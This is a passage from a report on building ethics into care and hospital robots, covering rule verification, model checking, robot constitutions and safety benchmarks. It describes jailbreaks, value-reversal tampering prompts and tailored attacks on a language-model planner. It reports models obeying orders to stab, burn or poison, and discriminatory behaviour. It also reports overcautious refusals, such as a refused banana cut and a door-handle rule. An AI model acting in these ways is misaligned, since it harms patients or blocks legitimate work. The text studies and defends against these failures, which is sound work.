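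To test whether A is redundant alongside B and C, the tool looks for a sequence in which the robot obeys B and C but breaks A. It again finds none, because obeying B and C already gets the curtains open within 20 minutes, so the team can delete A. If rule C allowed 40 minutes, the curtains could open after 35, and the team would need A. A redundant rule does no harm at first, but someone may later change one rule and forget to update those that overlap with it.

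The tool can also check whether rules are too strict or leave gaps, but people must first specify what the robot should be able to do and what it should never do. In one example, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, so it has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the team also wants it to stay with the patient for half an hour, the rules are too strict. To find gaps, the solver searches for a sequence of events in which the robot obeys every rule and something unwanted still happens, but it can only search for dangers that people have described.

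### Nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, not all of them robots. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand before the tool checked them.

| System | Rules | Conflicts | Redundant rules | Too strict | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care robot (ALMI) | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
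| Forest protection | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Body sensors for patients | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Factory robot arm | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Emergency department triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Checks on data-processing agreements | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver attention monitor | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

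The table lists 68 problems in total, excluding six warnings that the participants dismissed as spurious. The paper's abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, give 40 for what appears to be the same work, so the exact total is uncertain.

The 20 conflicts are the best evidence for the tool, because the participants had already read, discussed and agreed on the rules. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and arose only in narrow circumstances, so it would be easy to miss by hand. The tool took less than a minute to check each system. The participants thought that using it instead of their review meetings would have saved them at least ten hours. However, the people who wrote the rules and the people who built the tool all co-wrote the paper, although they worked in separate groups.

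Most problems were gaps in the rules, and the most common fix was to add a rule. Some gaps required an ethical decision first. For example, the participants had to discuss whether the system should stop a patient from disconnecting her own health sensors. The software can show that the rules allow this, but a lawyer and a doctor may reasonably disagree about whether the rules should allow it.

Kolyakov and colleagues later made the tool easier to use for people who do not program. It now completes words as they type, points out errors and hides sensor readings unrelated to a conflict. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each tried the old and new versions, and all four worked faster with the new one. They used the two versions on different systems, though, so some of the improvement may come from easier problems. When it finds a gap, the new version lists existing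 rules the team might change. This helped when the list had three rules, but much less when it had nine.

### Putting the rules on a robot

A consistent set of rules still has to run on a machine. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate SLEEC rules into logic that ordinary solvers on robot platforms can process. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built an ethical layer that applies nine SLEEC rules while a robot works. Their robot would help diabetic patients at a rehabilitation centre with exercise and meals.

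One rule covers a patient who is not exercising. Normally, the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. If she has done too few repetitions, it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she would like to continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues intend the robot to encourage the patient before checking for a physical problem, to avoid unnecessary interruptions. If a patient stopped because her knee hurt, the robot would first encourage her to keep going. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program, but a nurse would probably ask about the knee first.

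The team asked four experts to review the rules, and one proposed adding a rule for patients who complain during exercise. But all four were computing researchers who had published work on SLEEC rules. Patients and nurses might have raised different objections.

The experts also disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without her consent. Two thought it protected her autonomy, while a third considered it simply a legal requirement. The team adopted the third expert's view, which changed the rule's label but not the robot's behavior.

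In 750 tests with random conditions, the software chose the expected response every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104. The delay grew roughly with the square of the total number of rules and exceptions, but it stayed small for rule sets as large as the published ones. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem for decisions such as when to encourage a patient.

The tests supplied the conditions directly, so no robot had to judge whether a patient was in pain. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, but that prototype could not yet handle time limits such as the one-minute wait.

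### A shared vocabulary

Teams that write rules separately may use the same word differently. One team might call any leak of a patient's data a violation, while another might use the word only when the robot leaked the data. IEEE 7007-2021 addresses this problem with an *ontology*, a set of definitions for the concepts in a field and the relations between them. It defines concepts such as norms, agents and ethical violations in formal logic so that software can use them.

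Under a definition of this kind, a violation might consist of a norm, an agent it applies to, and an act by that agent that breaks it. If two manufacturers used the same definition, an investigator could compare their robots' logs. IEEE 7000 gives a team a process for choosing its values, while IEEE 7007 supplies terms for stating the resulting norms. It does not specify what those norms should be, such as whether the curtains should stay closed.

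### Words with blurred edges

Suppose a patient tells a robot not to come too close. An ordinary program needs a cut-off, such as 100 centimetres, so it treats 99 centimetres as too close and 101 as acceptable. *Fuzzy logic* instead rates how far each distance counts as "too close", from 0 (not at all) to 1 (definitely). The developers might give 50 centimetres or less a rating of 1 and 150 centimetres or more a rating of 0. If the rating falls evenly in between, 80 centimetres gets 0.7. The robot can slow down as the rating rises, but it still needs a cut-off for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to stop.

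Assadi and Inverardi apply this idea to the curtain rule. The user gives each kind of clothing a score for how dressed it makes her. In their example, a top scores 0.4, trousers 0.5 and a dress 1, and she counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8, so a top with trousers is enough but a hat and one sock are not. This works well for modesty because people's standards differ and each user can set her own.

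Distress is harder to score. The program puts the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature each into one of three overlapping groups, such as low, medium and high. Rules then match each combination of groups to a level of distress, scored as 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. There are 81 combinations, and someone has to decide the level of distress for each.

More than one rule can apply at once, because a heart rate can be partly medium and partly high. Each rule gets a weight equal to the lowest degree to which any of the four measurements fits it. The final score is a weighted average:

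distress = sum of (weight × level) ÷ sum of weights

If a rule for medium distress has a weight of 0.55 and a rule for high distress has a weight of 0.45, the score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635, which is the score Assadi and Inverardi use in their example. It exceeds their threshold of 0.6 for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

They argue that high distress dominates above 0.6. But 0.635 is closer to the value for medium distress than for high distress, and the medium rule has more weight in the calculation above. Another designer could reasonably have kept the curtains closed. They also classify a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium for a 40-year-old, although a resting pulse of 150 would worry most nurses. Fuzzy logic usefully makes these choices visible as numbers, but the numbers need a better justification.

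Fuzzy rules can also contain the same kinds of mistakes as ordinary ones. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, check them by turning them into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions and conclusions, and bars stand for rules. A program then works out which states the net can reach. The method looks for four faults:

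- A rule depends on a fact that nothing supplies, or reaches a conclusion that nothing uses.
- Two chains of rules lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts.
- Rules depend on one another in a circle, so the reasoning may never end.
- A rule repeats what other rules already provide.

These checks would not catch a badly chosen distress threshold, because rules can be free of all four faults and still use the wrong number.

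### Searching every combination of beliefs

Developers can use *model checking* to find out whether the robot's program follows the rules, which checking the rules against one another does not show. Model checking exhaustively searches everything the program, or a model of it, can do. It suits BDI agents because their rules are explicit.

Suppose a care robot's ethical layer has two rules and applies the first one whose condition is true:

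1. If the woman has not agreed to a call, do not call.
2. If she is on the floor, call for help.

The developers want to prove a property: whenever the robot believes that she is on the floor and unresponsive, it calls. The program uses three beliefs, each of which can be true or false, so there are eight combinations. In these four, the robot believes that she is on the floor:

| She responds | She has agreed to a call | Robot's choice | Result |
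|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Calls | Property does not apply |
| Yes | No | Does not call | Property does not apply |
| No | Yes | Calls | Property holds |
| No | No | Does not call | Property fails |

The last row is a *counterexample*, and it shows the developers what to repair. They could add a new first rule telling the robot to call if she is on the floor and unresponsive. A second search would then find no failures. With 20 yes-or-no beliefs there are more than a million combinations, which is too many to check by hand, but a computer can check them all.

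Model checkers can also search through sequences of events. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers designed the ALMI robot to finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot spent three minutes on the ingredients before abandoning them and called for help two minutes later, but the rule allowed only four minutes. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this, because the robot normally responded to a fall almost at once.

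### What Dennis and colleagues proved

Dennis and colleagues applied model checking to their version of the consequence engine, the ethical layer that predicts the outcome of each possible action before choosing one. Their checker, AJPF, runs the program itself and explores every way it could continue, so there is no need for a separate model that might differ from the program.

One set of proofs covered the engine on its own, with four unnamed actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human is in a collision, or the robot is. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 65,536 combinations, and AJPF covered them all. One property they proved can be written like this, where *a₁* to *a₄* are the actions and □ means "always":

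□(selected(a₁) ∧ human-falls(a₁) → human-falls(a₂) ∧ human-falls(a₃) ∧ human-falls(a₄))

In words, if the engine selects an action that it predicts will let the human fall, it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that the engine selects an action that sends the robot into the hole only if every alternative would also do so or would harm the human through a fall or a collision. The engine therefore applies its priorities correctly, whatever the simulator predicts.

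Before this, they had checked the engine and a robot together in their simulated world of 25 squares, where two humans might walk into a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that both humans stayed safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and one of the humans. They did prove the weaker property that each human did not fall if the robot believed that the human was in danger and that it had a clear path to them.

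A second program calculated that the first human never fell, but the second fell about 72% of the time. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The engine applied its priorities correctly at every step, but it evaluated only one move at a time, so it could not take the blocked path into account when choosing the first move.

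Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that the engine rates an outcome as equally bad in every context. They consider this too simple for homes, where a person's privacy can conflict with the need to report a problem.

### Choosing the least bad plan

A robot may also have to choose between plans that all break some principle. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents a BDI agent that uses an ethical policy to choose between plans, and proves that it carries out the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Some of the same researchers had earlier proved, in work on autonomous vehicles, that an agent never chooses a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. If every plan breaks a principle, the agent chooses the least unethical one.

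This is a stronger guarantee than a simple ban can give. If a delivery robot's brakes fail and it must hit either a trolley or a patient, a ban on collisions rules out both choices. With a ranking that treats hitting the patient as worse, the robot would choose the trolley. But people must supply the ranking, and the proof does not show that the ranking is right.

Bremner and colleagues applied this kind of proof to a controller that they also ran on real robots. They verified that its BDI agent follows Asimov's three laws, as their program interprets them, and they describe the controller as the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. The robots ran a Python program, which the team's software converted into a form that AJPF could check. The result therefore depends on that conversion being accurate.

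### Labelling actions as forbidden

Developers can also build deontic categories into the model they check by labelling each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Ghosh and Smith did this for a drone in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead derived a controller's obligations from the values of its possible futures.

Their drone has to taxi past obstacles at an airport and take off. It may move forward, must take off if nothing is in its way, and must not steer into an obstacle. Their software starts with links between all possible situations, then removes the links that involve a forbidden action. An ordinary model checker, NuSMV, then checks what remains, for example to see whether any route leads to take-off. With 3 to 40 obstacles, each check took about 41 to 116 milliseconds.

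These times show that the method is practical for a small model. They provide little evidence about ethics, because the software removed the forbidden actions before the search began and the only wrong the drone could do was hit something. The question about take-off is also weak, because a "yes" means only that at least one route works, and the drone might not take it. To guarantee safety, developers would have to ask about every route.

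### What the proof does not cover

A proof about a BDI ethical layer shows that the program's choice satisfies the property for every combination of beliefs in the search. The robot can still do the wrong thing if a belief is false. For example, it might mistake the sound of a television for an answer from the woman on the floor.

A robot's belief about consent can also go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot's software makes decisions in fractions of a second, so someone has to decide how often the robot should ask again. If a user agreed to emergency calls on Monday and changed her mind on Wednesday, even a verified program will act on Monday's answer until it receives the new one.

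Poor predictions cause the same problem. Bremner and colleagues' simulator assumes that a person walks in a straight line. If a child turns round to pick up a toy, the robot may go to the wrong place even though the proof about its choice is still valid.

Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they argue that verifiers can show that its actions are "taken for the right reasons". They would verify the robot's decisions mathematically and use established engineering methods to validate the lower-level control software.

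This reply is good for false beliefs and poor predictions. Engineers can measure how often a fall detector fails, and after an accident, investigators who have a proof about the decision program can concentrate on the sensors, the simulator and the rules. The reply is less convincing when the rule itself is bad, because the "right reasons" are only those that people wrote into the program. The aggressive robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game also followed a consistent rule, and a model checker could prove that it always chose the outcome it predicted would be worst for the player.

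## What changes when a language model plans the robot's actions?

A model checker can search a robot's ethical rules only if someone has written them into its program. Many newer robots run on large neural networks trained on text, images and recordings of movement, and these networks contain no list of rules.

### How a model runs a robot

Google DeepMind's robots use one model to plan and another to move. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks with people, works out the steps of a task and tracks progress. It passes each step to a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers can also connect the planning model to a robot's existing controls. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes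 doing this with Boston Dynamics' robot Spot, which then fetched a snack on request. In November, Google DeepMind released a newer action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

A general-purpose language model can also do both jobs. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a toolkit for testing robots, gives such models camera images and a set of commands for moving robot arms.

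Suppose a delivery robot with separate planning and action models squeezes past the patient with the walking frame. An engineer can read the plan, because it is text, but it may contain only "take the medicine to room 12". The action model, a learned policy with no written rule about patients, produced the movement, so the tools that find conflicts between SLEEC rules cannot check it.

### Rules in ordinary language

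Developers can write rules in plain English and include them in the model's instructions. *AutoRT* (2024), a Google DeepMind project, introduced the term *robot constitution* for a list of such rules. To collect training data, AutoRT used a large model to propose tasks for robots based on their camera images. The constitution guided the proposals, and the model then used it to criticise them.

People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, object that a handwritten list will miss most of the rare situations in which people get hurt. They generated rules from invented accidents instead:

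1. They took an ordinary picture of a home or office from a robot's camera or a camera on someone's head.
2. A language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator made it.
3. The language model invented several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg suits a demolition robot but not a butler clearing away dinner.
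4. The model wrote rules against the bad outcomes, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

This produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. A merging program therefore checks each one and keeps only those that the constitution does not already cover and that create no ethical conflict. In an optional last stage, a language model repeatedly generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule to handle it. For example, an amendment to Asimov's First Law requires the robot to minimise harm, so that it could still perform life-saving surgery.

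Amending makes the rules much longer. One constitution of 128 rules grew from about 12,500 characters to almost 300,000 after ten rounds, about the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution and have the final say, but a hospital committee is unlikely to read one that long carefully.

### How much does a constitution help?

The ASIMOV benchmark, which the same team built, tests whether a model's judgements match people's. Each question describes or shows a scene and gives an instruction, and the model judges whether the instruction is undesirable. If the model has a constitution, it judges whether the instruction violates that constitution. The questions come from the edited pictures, injury reports from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

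The team also ran the test with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying any constitution. This imitates a model that someone has tampered with. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
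| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team's main result is 84.3%, the highest average score. In normal use, the longest constitution in the table scored only about four points higher than no constitution, and one consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Most of the good judgement therefore evidently came from the model itself.

Long constitutions are more useful against tampering. A specific rule about a fence still works when the model's values are reversed, because whether a robot has left the fenced area does not depend on anyone's idea of good and bad. However, the table exaggerates this benefit, because a model without a constitution has no rules to follow when the prompt reverses its values and also has to answer a vaguer question.

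Even the best constitution in the table gave the wrong answer to about one question in eight in normal use. The benchmark concentrates on awkward cases, so a delivery robot would probably make fewer mistakes on an average day. But some of the mistakes involved ordinary things. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. One generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which would leave a delivery robot stuck at closed doors.

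Sermanet and colleagues point out that some healthcare establishments might want a human supervisor present at all times, so even the door-handle rule could be right in some of them. They recommend that people edit each constitution for the place where the robot will work. They also warn that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require a safety guarantee.

### Recognising danger in a description and in a room

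A model can judge a written scene correctly and still fail to protect anyone in a real one. The robot has to notice the danger through its camera, choose a response that its body can carry out, and finish in time. If it succeeded at each step 90% of the time, and the failures were independent, it would complete all three only about 73% of the time.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested parts of this chain with a second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures paired with limits on what the robot can do. One scene comes from a hospital report about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, judge its severity, and predict whether telling the grandmother would help. The leading models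 of September 2025 did worse as the questions moved from describing a danger to doing something about it:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge whether an action makes the scene safer | 74% correct for the best models |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best models |
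| Point only to objects that the robot can handle safely | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The last task gives the model facts about the robot's body, for example that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and that the robot cannot lift anything over 20. The model must then estimate from a picture which objects are too heavy. GPT-5 was 40 points less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in written scenes, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 points less accurate. Smaller models generally scored lower than large ones, which matters because a robot often needs a small, fast model on board.

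Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the videos to estimate the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. On average, its estimates were within 0.75 seconds of the moment that people chose. That is impressive for a model watching a video, but an error of that size could still make a robot too late to stop a toddler from reaching a hot pan.

These models are no longer current. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July 2026, made significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume work once the area was clear. A different kind of video test required the model to find the moment when a task reaches a critical point, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its answers were still off by 0.96 seconds on average, during which an adult can walk more than a metre.

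Google DeepMind also introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic with this model. It tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts if a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. These tests are closer to a robot's real work than multiple-choice questions are. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, also argues that fixed text questions are a useful but limited guide to how these systems will act, and that testing should move beyond them.

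### Dangerous orders and unequal treatment

In September 2026 a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, which tests whether models refuse dangerous orders when they control real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, received five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model received each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time.

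A robot arm that does not refuse a harmful task may still fail to complete it. But a robot that is harmless only because it is clumsy will become more dangerous as its skills improve.

*Inspect Robots* tested six models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5, on four of the RoboHarm tasks. The team set up the test and ran the first model in less than two days, so a robot maker could reasonably repeat such a test whenever it changes models.

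Google DeepMind's own results are much better, but they measure resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In November 2026 it released a benchmark called ASIMOV-Jailbreak and reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the jailbreaks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). A model that resists jailbreaks may still obey a plain harmful request that sounds like housework, and several of RoboHarm's tasks involve household objects such as a toaster and a burner.

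A robot can also follow harmless orders in a discriminatory way. Hundt and colleagues examined both problems in a 2024 paper whose title states their conclusion, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They tested whether language models discriminate directly in tasks that researchers had proposed for robots, such as deciding how close to come to a person, which facial expression to show, and how to behave in a rescue or when helping at home. They also tested how the models judged the safety of requests in context. The paper followed up an earlier study in which an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as human less often than images of people of other races.

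Safety limits would not catch this kind of discrimination. A delivery robot could keep two metres from some patients and one metre from others without breaking a rule to stay at least half a metre away. Developers could test for it by giving the model the same scene many times and changing only the description of the person.

RoboHarm and *Inspect Robots* have tested newer models on dangerous orders but not for discrimination, so their results do not show whether the problem Hundt and colleagues warned about has decreased.

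### Turning plain rules into logic

A constitution leaves the language model to apply the rules as well as interpret them. In RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, a language model interprets the rules but an ordinary program enforces them. Before the robot starts, people supply general rules and a list of the robot's commands. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid areas that may be hazardous. While the robot works, it builds a map of the places, objects and people it has detected. RoboGuard then checks each plan in four steps:

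1. A language model reads the rules and the map and works out what each rule requires in this place. It never receives the user's instructions, so the user cannot talk it out of a rule.
2. The model writes the requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.
3. A program joins the formulas together and checks the robot's plan against them.
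4. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out unchanged. If it fails, the robot follows the safety formulas instead.

For example, suppose the map shows that a nurse is examining a patient in room 12. From the privacy rule, the model might derive this formula:

□¬goto(room 12)

While the formula is in force, the robot must never go to room 12. The program would reject any plan that included a visit there, however reasonable the user made it sound.

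Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the robot's final plan always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not cover the first step, in which the model writes those formulas. If the model does not connect the examination with privacy, it writes no formula about room 12, and the robot goes in with a plan that satisfies every formula.

The team tested RoboGuard on a planner that used the language model GPT-4o. They wrote 70 dangerous requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and tried each one on randomised maps of three kinds of site. The table shows how often the robot would have carried out an unsafe plan.

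| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| In a standard disguise | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Tailored to deceive the planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Tailored by an attacker who can see RoboGuard's workings and the map | Not applicable | 5.2% |

With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the tailored attacks succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, though the team used only 35 dangerous requests.

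The remaining failures happened when the language model wrote the wrong formulas or left one out. Some tests, for example, required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8% of the time when it didn't.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, the researchers told the real robot to find a person and run into them. Nobody was on the map yet, so RoboGuard allowed the search, then produced a formula to protect the person once the robot had detected them. This was the right behaviour, but RoboGuard would produce no formula for a patient whom the robot's sensors missed. The problem is worse for Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's governor, which has no map.

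### Handwritten law with learned predictions

Waldner and colleagues simulated a robot arm that combines learning and logic the other way round. People wrote its rules in defeasible deontic logic, and neural networks supply the facts. One network, a *world model*, predicts from a camera image how the scene will change after a push. Smaller programs then read the cube's position and the sign's colour from that prediction.

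These predictions were good on average but occasionally very bad. The average error in the cube's position was 3.1 centimetres, on a grid with cells 13.3 centimetres wide. The error was at least 6.7 centimetres, half a cell, in one push out of ten, and at least 19 centimetres in one out of a hundred. Errors like these caused most of the arm's violations.

The arm did respond to the law. When the sign allowed the cube in the centre, the arm moved it there in 53.5% of the cases where it could, compared with 7.4% when the sign forbade it. The software also logged each decision with the rule and facts behind it. By comparing the log with the true positions in the simulator, the team could tell whether a violation came from a bad prediction or from the reasoning. Tracing a violation to its cause is much harder when a language model applies a constitution, because the model can name a rule for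 its verdict, but its explanation may not describe how it reached that verdict.

Waldner and colleagues also tried a version that penalised violations instead of banning them. It would break a rule if doing so brought the cube at least half a cell closer to its goal. It reached the goal in 95.8% of runs but kept the whole cube out of the centre in only 44.8%, compared with 65.5% for the strict version. A rule in a language model's prompt is arguably closer to a penalty than to a ban, because it competes with everything else in the prompt, including the user's request.

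### Wider coverage, weaker guarantees

Rules written in ordinary language don't require anyone to foresee every situation. A SLEEC rule about a fall works only if the team thought of falls and gave the robot a way to detect them. A constitutional rule to seek help when a situation becomes unsafe also covers a choking visitor, a gas leak and a child on a window sill. If the woman with the care robot fell in her hallway, this rule might well lead the robot to call for help even if no programmer had thought of falls.

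The same rules can have different effects in different language models. With Asimov's laws as its constitution, GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.0% of the injury questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 87.6% correctly with the same laws, about two percentage points worse than with no constitution. A hospital that updates its robots' language model may therefore change how they behave even if their rules stay the same, so it should repeat its tests after every update. Explicit rules in a BDI agent do not have this problem, and a proof about them remains valid until somebody edits the program.

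RoboGuard has some of both advantages, because its general rules can apply to places the developers never saw and its program enforces every formula. However, the three rules in the tests only limited what the robot could do, so, like any veto, they would not make it call for help.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, in which the model reasons about safety before it acts and can also trigger separate low-level systems, for example to avoid collisions. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The layers work only if they do not all miss the same hazard. If the planner and the model that checks its plans use the same camera and both miss a patient in a dark corridor, the second model adds no protection, but a laser scanner with its own stopping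 circuit would still detect her.

Google DeepMind also states that its models' ability to stop when people come near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so it cannot replace the protective stop that industrial safety standards require. In the planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work and gives healthcare as the first example. A hospital could perhaps let the planner decide the order in which a robot collects linen, but not whether a patient gets heart medication on time.

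## How do the two approaches compare on the same robot?

Researchers have mostly tried ethical risk assessment on toys and hospital equipment, and formal rules on small laboratory robots, so a fair comparison needs a hypothetical robot. Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot to replace the four porters who do its night rounds. The robot is a waist-high, armless cabinet on wheels with a laser scanner, a microphone and a speaker. A wireless link connects it to a night desk staffed by one supervisor.

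At two in the morning, the robot is carrying an urgent blood sample that expires in 20 minutes. The laboratory is eight minutes away. A patient has fallen and is lying on the floor in the corridor ahead.

### The hazard table

Before buying the robot, the hospital and the manufacturer could follow BS 8611 and list its ethical hazards. This invented table rates likelihood and severity separately, because the standard's definition of ethical risk, as Winfield and colleagues quote it, includes both:

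| Hazard | Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the porters' jobs | Four people lose their jobs or their extra pay for nights | Certain | High | Consult the porters before the purchase; offer retraining; keep one porter on nights |
| Blocked corridors | The robot stops where a bed or an emergency team needs to pass | Medium | High | Mark waiting places along each route; let staff push the robot aside |
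| Sensor failure | The scanner misses a person who is lying down | Low | High | Add a second scanner near the floor; stop if the two disagree |
| Loss of patients' trust | Patients fear the robot or expect help that it cannot give | Medium | Medium | Slow down near people; tell new patients what the robot does |

Only the hospital's managers can carry out the mitigations in the first row, and they need to know who the four porters are as well as how many jobs will be lost. The UK-RAS Network describes Australian quarries where most of the equipment operators were Aboriginal women, so automation mainly affected one of the country's most disadvantaged groups. Those workers apparently received retraining, but a porter two years from retirement may not want it.

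The trust rating depends on whether the robot seems safe as well as whether it is safe. A nurse in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* worried that a patient could be frightened if such a device suddenly appeared at the bedside, and participants were especially concerned about people with cognitive diseases. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, designers should also assess perceived harm, because it can cause fear and stress. BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, an outline of the revised edition, warns that the measures it proposes may not be enough in every situation. For instance, telling new patients about the robot does little for someone who is confused when they arrive at night.

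The table has no row for the woman on the floor. The robot did not knock her over, so assessors who think only about harm from the robot could easily leave her out. A porter would be more likely to think of her, because porters walk the corridors all night and have probably found patients on the floor before. Once the porters have gone, nobody looks out for fallen patients on those walks unless the robot does, so the loss of the porters' jobs is a danger to patients as well as to the porters.

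If somebody does think of the fallen patient, the assessors can add a row for her. The mitigation would be for the robot to detect her and call the night desk, but this would not settle what the robot should do about the blood sample.

### Writing a rule for the fallen patient

A programmer needs an exact answer. Let *d* mean that the robot delivers the sample in time, and *h* that it stays with the patient until help arrives. If help is more than 12 minutes away, standard deontic logic produces a contradiction:

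| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Od | The robot ought to deliver the sample in time |
| 2 | Oh | It ought to stay with the patient until help arrives |
| 3 | O(h → ¬d) | If it stays that long, it cannot deliver in time |
| 4 | Oh → O¬d | A2 and modus ponens, line 3 |
| 5 | O¬d | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | ¬O¬d | A3 and modus ponens, line 1; contradicts line 5 |

Line 3 depends on the building and the staff, so the programmer has to supply it. If help comes sooner, the robot can wait and still reach the laboratory in time, so the two duties do not conflict.

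For the other cases, someone has to give one duty priority. The hospital would probably put the patient first. A ward can usually take a second sample, at the cost of another needle and a delay, while a patient on the floor may be bleeding or unconscious. The robot cannot lift her, but it can call for help, mark the place and let the supervisor talk to her through the speaker. With this priority, the rules might be:

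| Rule | When | The robot must | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone is on the floor | Call the night desk at once | None |
| 2 | Someone is on the floor | Stay with them | A member of staff takes over or sends the robot on |
| 3 | It is carrying a sample | Deliver the sample before it expires | Rule 2 requires it to stay |
| 4 | The sample is going to be late | Tell the ward and the laboratory | None |

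Rule 4 does the work of a contrary-to-duty obligation. The ward learns at minute 12 that it needs a new sample, instead of finding out after the old one has expired. The outcome depends on how quickly somebody comes:

| Staff take over after | Robot reaches the laboratory after | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 12 minutes | In time |
| 12 minutes | 20 minutes | Just in time |
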